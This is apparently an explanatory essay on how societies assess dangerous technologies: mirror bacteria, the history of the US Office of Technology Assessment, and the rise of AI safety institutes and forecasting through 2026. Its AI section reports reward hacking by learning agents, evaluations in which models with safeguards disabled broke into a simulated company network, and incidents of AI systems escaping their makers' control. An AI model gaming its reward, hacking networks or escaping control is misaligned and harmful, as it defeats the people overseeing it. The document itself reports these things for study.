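Mirror bacteria worry researchers because living things evolved defences that recognise molecules of the usual handedness. Human, animal and plant immune systems might fail to detect mirror bacteria or respond too weakly. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might not attack them, and many antibiotics might not work. If mirror bacteria could also find enough food, they could spread through people, farms and wild ecosystems with little to stop them, and nobody could recall them.

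Some scientists doubt that anyone could make mirror life soon. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, calls it far beyond present science. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that a mirror organism would need a whole parallel biochemistry whose parts all worked together. The researchers who raised the alarm largely agree, and estimated that making mirror life within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion.

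Such estimates can become outdated quickly. In July 2026 Adamala's team announced simple artificial cells that feed, grow and reproduce (Zimmer and Hernandez, 2026, *The New York Times*). Nobody had made a cell from scratch that could do so much, though these are not mirror cells. Three weeks later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still put mirror life 10 to 30 years away.

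Other critics question how much harm mirror life would do. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and would survive poorly. Others point out that some sugars in nature, including sugars on germs, already come in both mirror-image forms, and that the immune system recognises both. These objections are stronger than the objection that mirror life is far off, because if they are right, the danger would be small even after someone created it. Esvelt replies that nobody has yet made a serious case against the central claim. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford FSI's *Health Policy Forum* that he isn't convinced mirror life would end all life on Earth, but he thinks the risk is large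 enough to act on.

As with Brookhaven's collider, even a tiny chance of catastrophe could be a large risk. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* says the scientists who issued the warning can think of no use for mirror bacteria that would justify the risk. They want research on mirror molecules to continue, because it is useful in medicine and does not directly lead to mirror bacteria.

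How much research a ban would stop therefore depends on what it covers. Adamala would stop before anyone makes a mirror version of one important part of the cell. Zhu wants to make that part because it could produce drugs more efficiently, and he thinks it is far from a living organism. A ban on only whole mirror organisms would stop almost no research today, while one that also covers their components could end work that Zhu and others are already doing.

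It is also unclear what would end a pause. The report calls for one until there is "compelling evidence for reassurance". Experiments with mirror molecules and immune cells could supply some of that evidence, but nobody can fully test how a mirror bacterium behaves without making one. Biologists in the 1970s learned that their work was safe by doing it carefully, but the warning rules out learning about mirror organisms that way.

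The bioethicist Alta Charo described a similar difficulty at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on human gene editing advised holding off on heritable changes until there was a "societal consensus". They did not define the term, so in her view their moratorium amounted to a call for a ban. An open-ended pause may still be the right policy for mirror life, and Esvelt says it should perhaps last indefinitely, but its supporters should defend it as a ban.

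### What funders and governments decided

Eleven of the *Science* article's authors formed the advisory committee of a new charity, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. Its backers include Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists conferences that it coordinated in 2025 and 2026 with the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore.

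The fund also commissioned the National Academies to hold a workshop in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. The statement of task contained seven questions about the science, its uses, its risks and how to govern it. Over 26 presentations, speakers disagreed about how mirror cells would fare in nature. One said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was missing, and another said that it was too early to choose safety measures. Even Ellington, who doubts the danger, suggested a possible red line short of a complete organism. The proceedings report what individuals said, unlike a consensus study, in which a committee agrees on conclusions and the academies stand behind them.

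Funders moved faster. Sloan and other American organisations said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life. UKRI, Britain's main public funder of research, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Charo told the workshop that a bioethics committee of UNESCO, the United Nations' science and culture agency, had drafted a report calling for a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. By spring 2026, Ornes was describing the moratorium as UNESCO's recommendation. Neither the committee nor UNESCO can enforce it. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and accessible to more people.

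The American government went furthest. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous in specified ways, including, according to a footnote, creating mirror organisms. Scientists who fail to recognise and report prohibited work could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Outlawing privately funded work would require further legislation, and the policy generally does not restrict purely computational research. Agencies have 180 days to explain how they will apply it.

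### Two timetables

| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded worry | Pollack's call to Berg, 1971 | Purdue chemists' remark, 1992 |
| Public warning from within the field | September 1973 | December 2024 |
| Main academy meeting | Asilomar, February 1975 | Washington workshop, September 2025 |
| Who asked for the meeting | Berg's committee at the National Academy of Sciences | Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund |
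| Who paid | NIH and NSF | Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund |
| What the meeting decided | To resume most work with graded precautions | Nothing |
| First US government rules | Guidelines for NIH-funded work, June 1976 | Bar on federal funding, July 2026 |

The first academy meeting on mirror life came 33 years after the first recorded worry, compared with less than four years for recombinant DNA. The difference is mostly reasonable, because Berg was ready to do his experiment in 1971, while nobody in 1992 was close to making a mirror organism. The delay became harder to defend in 2019, when the American government began funding work towards mirror cells without consulting an immunologist.

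Government rules on mirror life came 19 months after researchers in the field spoke publicly, compared with 33 months for recombinant DNA. The mirror-life rules were also much easier to write, because no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had to specify how scientists should run experiments they were eager to do.

Funding is a weakness in the mirror life case. Government agencies paid for Asilomar, whereas Open Philanthropy helped to start the inquiry into mirror life, employed one of the people who warned other scientists, and later supported the charity that paid for the academies' workshop. The workshop included critics, and the funder's early suspicion doesn't make the technical report wrong. But the most detailed assessment of mirror life still comes from scientists who want to prevent it. A government-funded consensus study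 could check their reasoning and advise on which components, if any, should be off limits.

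## Permanent offices for technology assessment

A committee appointed to study mirror life would disband once it had reported, as the 2006 committee on molecular manufacturing did. A permanent office keeps its staff and budget after a report comes out, so it can brief legislators, update its findings and start on another subject. It also needs a routine for choosing subjects, and that routine largely determines which technologies it notices early.

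The best-known example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which the US Congress created in 1972 and closed in 1995. Legislators had complained for years that they lacked technical advisers of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), Senator Edward Bartlett objected in 1963 that committees relied on the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money. Congress also wanted warning of future problems, so the law required OTA to provide "early indications" of a technology's likely benefits and harms. A legislator who needs advice on this month's bill has little use for a warning about something decades away, and an encyclopedia article, *Office of Technology Assessment*, calls the combination of the two aims uneasy.

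### From a request to a report

A board of six senators and six representatives, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, governed OTA. The chair of any congressional committee could request a study, and usually did so with the committee's senior member from the other party. The board or OTA's director could also propose one. No full assessment could begin without the board's approval.

*Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, lists fifteen stages in an OTA study. OTA's staff first talked to committee aides about what they needed, and sometimes suggested the subject themselves. The board then considered whether the technology's effects would be large, imminent and perhaps irreversible, and whether OTA could afford the study and add anything new. Aides had usually settled any disagreements beforehand, so board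 meetings averaged less than an hour.

A small team then carried out the assessment, and outside contractors wrote large parts of it. An advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups usually met three times to criticise the work, and up to 100 outside reviewers might also comment. The director and the board had to approve the final text, which generally set out options without recommending any.

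A full assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost $500,000 on average. At 15 to 20 a year, these studies would have used between half and two-thirds of OTA's 1984 budget of $14.8 million. OTA also published shorter background papers, which did not need the board's approval. It had issued 755 reports of all kinds by the time it closed, according to its *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). By then it had about 200 staff and a budget of about $21 million.

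### The missile-defence studies

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for a defence that would remove the threat of nuclear missiles. His call led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme often called Star Wars. OTA expected Congress to ask about SDI, so it hired Ashton Carter to examine space-based weapons that would destroy missiles with beams of energy. Carter was a physicist and former OTA employee who later became secretary of defense. Two senators asked OTA to publish his paper in time for a hearing in April 1984. The paper cost $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board.

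Carter thought the prospect of a successful defence of this kind was too remote to guide national policy. The Defense Department complained of many errors and asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA's director, John Gibbons, consulted three outside experts, who advised him to let it stand. Warner objects that all three were unsympathetic to SDI. He also accuses OTA of releasing secrets. Carter and an OTA manager had shown the draft to an Army official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to other offices. They published it without those offices' clearance.

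OTA followed this with a full assessment in 1985 for the House Armed Services and Senate Foreign Relations committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises Questions on ‘Star Wars’*. SDI officials had not yet settled on a design for OTA to examine. That December, Congress used a spending law to order a more detailed study, in classified and public versions. Legislators wanted to know whether the system was feasible, whether it could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology, and whether anyone could write its software.

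The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) lists 18 members of its advisory panel. They included executives from two aerospace companies, scientists from three nuclear weapons laboratories, and David Parnas, a computer scientist who had already argued publicly that nobody could make SDI's software trustworthy. SDI's chief scientist was an observer on the panel. In January 1987 the office held one workshop on software and another on how the Soviet Union might respond.

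The most damaging finding was that, because of its software, the system had a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", defined as losing at least 90% of its performance, the first and only time it was needed. Large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after long use and many corrections, but nobody could test this one in a nuclear war beforehand. SDI officials answered that the problem was manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other weapons without testing the complete system. On optimistic assumptions, OTA thought a first version might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might stop anywhere from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them.

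Congress received the classified version at the end of August 1987, 20 months after ordering it. The public version took another nine months. OTA complained in the preface that the wheels of bureaucracy turned very slowly, "when they turned at all". From November to March, SDI staff helped OTA revise the whole report until both agreed that it contained no secrets. The Defense Department still refused to release the last three chapters, which described how an enemy might evade or attack the system. OTA protested that the chapters contained nothing new to potential enemies and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". It printed only the chapters' tables of contents and main conclusions.

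The press reported the software finding in April, before the public version came out. The Los Angeles Times headline, *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, overstated the finding, since OTA had said only that nobody could be confident the system would work. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on SDI "both pernicious and distorted".

The assessment was serious but gave no early warning. Although OTA's staff acted quickly in 1983, they did so only after the president had described the idea on television.

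### Why Congress closed the office

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994, and a month later the party's senators voted to recommend abolishing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The following June, the House voted three times within twelve hours on an amendment to keep a smaller version of the office. The amendment passed the first time. The second time, it failed by one vote when the presiding officer closed the voting while two supporters were still hurrying down the aisle. After an uproar, the House voted again and the amendment passed. The Senate set aside a similar amendment, and a last attempt failed on a tie in the committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills. OTA stopped work at the end of September 1995.

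The closure saved $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995). Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's work but said other agencies could do it. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, later wrote that OTA's reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. By OTA's own account, the office became a symbol of the new leaders' ability to shrink government. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2004 article that attributed Republican opposition to reviving OTA mainly to a belief that it was biased.

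Slowness alone can't explain the closure, because Congress had tolerated it for two decades while raising OTA's budget. The argument about duplication was also weak. Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out that the General Accounting Office, one of the proposed substitutes, employed auditors and accountants, not scientists.

The charge of bias looks weaker given who defended the office. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Republican on OTA's board, had asked for an ethics inquiry into Carter's paper in 1984, but in 1995 he co-sponsored the amendment to save OTA. Curt Weldon, a Republican who oversaw military research in the House, said OTA's studies had helped justify an extra $800 million for missile defence. Most likely the new leaders wanted a quick and visible cut, and the old complaints made OTA an easy choice. The Library of Congress, a rival agency, also lobbied against both rescue amendments, which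 would have taken money from its budget.

### Successors in America and Europe

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart it, but the final budget left the money out. Meanwhile, Congress had been giving some of the work to its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. *Technology Assessment 2.0* (Lin, 2011) notes that the early assessments mostly covered narrow subjects related to counterterrorism, such as biometric checks at borders, and that auditors had little experience of prediction.

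GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019, which grew from 49 people that year to 129 in July 2022 (GAO 2022). GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers by March 2025, and had given Congress more than 90 technical consultations in 2024. The team published at most five or six assessments a year, about a third of OTA's rate in 1984, but its explainers and consultations reach legislators much faster than a 300-page study.

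European parliaments set up their own versions of OTA while it was still open. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 with private donations, and Parliament took over its funding in 1993. It is best known for POSTnotes, four-page briefings that members can read before a debate. In 1990 several of these offices formed the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network, whose shared database now includes GAO's work. European offices are also vulnerable to politics. The Danish Board of Technology, known for asking panels of ordinary citizens to judge new technologies, lost its state funding and became a private foundation in 2012.

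### Subjects that nobody requests

Most of these offices spend their time answering legislators' questions. But legislators can't ask about a technology they have never heard of, and have little reason to ask about one that won't matter before the next election. OTA's founders wanted long-term studies of whole fields, but according to Lin, narrow, urgent requests came to dominate its work. In its last year it reported on fish at hydroelectric dams, grain dust explosions and prostate cancer screening. These subjects were useful to study but didn't require early warning. The board's preference for "imminent" effects also counted against anything as distant as molecular manufacturing.

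There is little evidence that such offices spotted important technologies early, and most of it comes from their supporters. Amo Houghton, the last chair of OTA's board, pointed out that OTA's 1975 report on oil-tanker safety was still worth reissuing in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The report showed good foresight, but about a familiar technology. GAO published an assessment of solar geoengineering in 2011, five years after Crutzen's essay. Nobody appears to have counted how many transformative technologies these offices identified early and how many they missed.

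Other American agencies have missed some emerging technologies. Rejeski recounts in *Public Policy on the Technological Frontier* that an industrial hygienist, Gerald Coles, warned in a 1992 letter to *Nature* that ultra-thin artificial fibres might harm the workers who handled them. In 1998 *Science* asked whether carbon nanotubes, one such material, were the next asbestos. Several nanoscientists played down the danger, including Richard Smalley, Drexler's opponent. The Environmental Protection Agency did not announce until 2008 that it would enforce safety reviews before manufacture. When *Wired* asked three federal agencies how they would regulate synthetic biology, officials had to ask what it was.

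These failures need different remedies. The officials who had never heard of synthetic biology needed someone to tell them about it. The nanotube warning had already appeared in two of the most prominent scientific journals, but nobody had a duty to act on it. Rejeski proposes that each regulatory agency appoint an early warning officer with three or four staff, who would brief the agency's head every month, whether or not anyone had asked. This arrangement would cost far less than a full assessment, which at the National Academy of Sciences often took up to two years and cost at least $1.5 million.

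Some governments already do something similar called horizon scanning, a regular search for early signs of change. Singapore has had a national programme since 2004, POST publishes scans for Parliament, and GAO (2025) lists horizon scanning among its services to Congress. One of the few checks on the method comes from conservation science. In 2009 William Sutherland of Cambridge University and his colleagues chose 15 little-known subjects that might affect wildlife. Ten years later they judged that five, including microplastics and synthetic meat, had become widely important, while three had not emerged at all. That is a respectable record, but they were judging their own choices, and the exercise can't show what they overlooked. A scan also produces only a list, and someone still has to pay for a study of any item on it.

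In October 2026 a bipartisan group of House members introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology, according to Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) presents the bill as the latest of several attempts to revive OTA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argues that a new office could win legislators' loyalty by showing them what is coming, so that they bring their questions early. To do that, the office would need money to study some subjects before any legislator asked about them.

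## How the risks of advanced AI came to be assessed

Within two days in November 2023, the United States and Britain each announced a government institute to test advanced AI models. A permanent office devoted to one technology can assess it without waiting for a legislator to ask. The two institutes were created partly out of a fear, by then more than 70 years old, that people might lose control of machines cleverer than themselves.

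### Three early warnings

In a 1951 lecture the British mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines would soon overtake people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), warned in *Science* that a machine might act too fast for anyone to step in. He concluded that people had better be sure beforehand that its goal is the one they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, Turing's wartime colleague at Bletchley Park, pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine better than people at all such tasks could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

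Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had taught a computer to play draughts, published a rebuttal to Wiener's article in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out human intentions. This missed much of Wiener's point, because Wiener feared machines that would exactly follow instructions people had chosen badly.

No research field followed, mainly because researchers had nothing to experiment on. A scientist in 1965 who wanted to study how to control a superhuman machine would have had to guess at every detail of its design. The fields that Snodin and Kinniment studied all had a prototype before they became self-sustaining, but in this case there was no prototype of either the machine or the danger.

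AI's embarrassing record of overpromising also discouraged researchers from warning that their machines might become too powerful. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council and found that it had fallen far short of its promises, and much of its British funding ended.

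The long silence probably cost little before about 2010, since work done in 1970 would have concerned the wrong kind of machine.

### Small institutes and a bad name

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI. He soon decided that the project could be disastrous and began studying how to make such an AI safe instead. The institute later became MIRI, which published Grace's study of Szilard. In 2005 Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

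The main American society of AI researchers held a review in 2009. Its panel met at Asilomar, the site of the recombinant DNA meeting. The panel reported general scepticism about an intelligence explosion but favoured more research on how to predict the behaviour of complex software.

The vocabulary used to discuss advanced AI made the subject easy to ridicule. Eden (2016) explains in *The Singularity Controversy* that writers used "singularity" for two very different events: one in which artificial minds far surpass people and may threaten them, and another in which people merge with their technology and escape disease and ageing. Newspapers confused the two, and critics often attacked the plots of films such as *Terminator*, in which a hostile machine hunts people down. Careful writers rejected that story and worried instead about a system indifferent to people, which might harm them while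 pursuing some other goal.

Eden organised conference sessions on the subject in 2009 and 2010, and co-edited a 2013 book in which a critic answered each essay. He complains that opponents treated the whole debate as illegitimate, calling it the "Rapture of the Nerds", instead of disputing particular claims. An American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". Eden was defending a debate he had helped to create, but the mockery he describes resembles the treatment of cold fusion and molecular manufacturing.

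AI risk avoided this problem partly because well-known scientists took it up. In May 2014 Hawking warned about it in a newspaper article with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and two physicists. One of the physicists, Frank Wilczek, had reviewed the safety of Brookhaven's collider. That summer Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller which argued that a machine could be extremely capable and still have goals that nobody would endorse.

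### Something to work on

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity whose founders included Jaan Tallinn, invited AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who were worried about the risks of AI. An open letter from the conference called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial", and thousands signed it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million, and by July it had chosen 37 projects to share about $7 million.

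Two months after the conference, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implied that the danger was very far off and that nobody could usefully work on it yet. The first claim was a respectable opinion in 2015, but researchers began to disprove the second within about a year.

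*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, used a cleaning robot as its main example. A robot rewarded only for moving a box quickly may knock over a vase in its way. If it is rewarded when its camera shows no mess, it may learn to cover the camera. Engineers could study problems like these on existing machines, without settling whether superhuman AI was possible.

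That December, OpenAI described a real but harmless case of the badly chosen goals Wiener had worried about. An AI was playing a boat-racing video game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did.

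In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried a remedy in which a person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like what they wanted. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated figure had learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make its language models follow instructions, so safety research also helped make ChatGPT a success.

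Governments were still uninterested in extreme risks. In October 2016, an Obama White House report said that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". But when Grace and her colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers that year, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of the people they contacted replied, and those who worried most may have been more likely to reply.

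### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models |
| 24 April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on AI models |
| 1 May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, announces that he has left Google |
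| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, a California charity, publishes a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park, and the American and British institutes are announced |

Governments acted in 2023, possibly because people could see what AI was able to do, famous scientists had signed warnings, and charities had spent years funding work on the subject.

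The order of events suggests that visible advances in AI, rather than experts' warnings, prompted governments to act. No government built an institute in response to the 2015 letter, although Hawking, Musk and thousands of researchers had signed it. Britain promised its £100 million before Hinton left Google and before the statement on extinction. Visibility seems to have mattered more than capability itself. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to software developers since 2020, and ministers took little notice. ChatGPT ran on an improved descendant of GPT-3, but anyone could try it free on a web page, and an estimated 100 million people were using it within about two months.

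The April taskforce was meant largely to help Britain build and adopt AI. The emphasis on extreme risk grew after the warnings of May. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement, and the taskforce became the British institute. AI's capabilities do not explain why governments asked about loss of control, since an official alarmed by ChatGPT could just as easily have studied jobs or fake news.

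Hinton's warning was more persuasive than most because he had changed his mind. He had previously thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or longer, and he left his job so that he could speak freely. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the May statement, so officials could no longer treat the idea as a concern only of outsiders. But experts were divided. Of the two researchers who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton, Yoshua Bengio also signed the statement, while Yann LeCun dismissed the fear.

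Charitable funding had existed since 2015 without leading governments to act, so it cannot have been enough alone. But it shaped which people and methods were available once they wanted to. Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the field, including the charity behind the May statement, and Politico reported in October 2023 that it also funded fellows in congressional offices. A small non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, which gave governments a working example to copy. The center's founder, Paul Christiano, had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the American institute.

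Most likely, ChatGPT determined when governments paid attention, the signatories made it respectable to ask about extreme risk, and the funders supplied people who knew how to begin. Because this happened only once, and within a year, nobody can say with confidence what would have followed if any one of the three had been missing.

### Testing by the British institute

The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, has the strongest claim to be carrying out serious assessment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including chemistry, biology and hacking.

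The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) shows how AI risks are assessed. It describes tests in which models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. In April the first model had completed an easier exercise, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. The new network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

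The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, all of which made the test easier. The results therefore measure what the models can do without restraints rather than what a customer could make them do.

The results also show a problem with the method, because a test cannot distinguish a model that succeeds every time from a stronger one. The institute and a security firm took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to last much longer. Even a fast assessment can come after a product's release. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched it in the middle of the month, and the results became public at the start of December. That took three weeks, whereas a full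 study by the Office of Technology Assessment took one to two years.

The AI Security Institute (2026) sent its findings to Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter on 29 November, and his office published it the next day. The institute considers that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wants the G-20 group of large economies to reach an agreement on AI in 2027. He wants them to accept the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

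### The American centre and the White House accord

The American institute has had a harder time. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026).

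The centre still has access to important models. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement under which those three companies give the centre early versions of their models to test before release. In August the government and the leading companies agreed on a wider voluntary framework, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its rules are not public. The centre has also stopped publishing its results, and in August Congress began asking why.

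The centre's independence is also in doubt. Former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that its leaders now report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had unless the centre published its results.

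Meanwhile the government has asked companies to assess themselves. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after several incidents in which AI systems had escaped their makers' control. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

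Trump then set up a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December it met the companies and announced deadlines, which are listed in the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord. The audits could produce useful evidence, but each company will choose and pay its own auditor, and the accord has no legal force.

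### International reports

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, assesses published evidence rather than testing models as the institutes do. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a similar body with a wider membership, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members over American objections. The panel has to summarise the evidence every year without prescribing policy. Both projects give small countries access to expertise they could not afford. But a panel that relies on published research can't assess what companies have not disclosed, and an annual report on AI may be out of date within months.

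### Forecasts and results

Officials who plan for AI need some idea of how fast it will improve, but forecasters have often been wrong. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group, ran a four-month tournament on dangers to humanity. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 169 people took part. About half were experts and the rest "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. They worked in teams and had incentives to be accurate and to give persuasive reasons.

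One question was about AI reaching gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a very difficult contest for school students. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

The experts did better on that question and were also much more worried about AI. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with about 0.4% among the superforecasters. Their better forecast does not show that they are right about extinction, because someone can correctly expect fast progress in mathematics and still misjudge what a powerful AI would do.

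Forecasters have also expected too much. When Simon's 20 years ended in 1985, machines could do very little of what people do. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because within five years, or perhaps ten, AI would read scans better than they did. Five years later hospitals were still hiring radiologists. People seem to have underestimated how fast AI would master well-defined tests and overestimated how quickly it would replace whole occupations.

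The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel covers both. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from 20 April to 11 May that included "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long the task takes human experts, that the model can complete at a given success rate. When the survey began, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the longest time horizon had risen in 18 days by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

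The same panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as commercially available AI that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical, and costs no more than five times as much as their labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters, and the experts gave a 75% chance that it would happen by 2065.

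News reports often leave out the "if". Dividing 50% by 80% gives 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% the experts assign to 2050 and the 75% they assign to 2065. This suggests they think AGI is more likely than not by about 2057. The estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

The wording is another difficulty, because the panellists are predicting what the panel will think. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* drew criticism for presenting answers to such a question as direct forecasts of events, and the institute corrected it.

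Forecasts have also been unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) notes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the researchers behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. An official would be unwise to base a policy on any single year. A plan that only makes sense if AGI is at least 20 years away would be just as risky, since the experts give about a one in five chance that it arrives by 2039.

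### What critics object to

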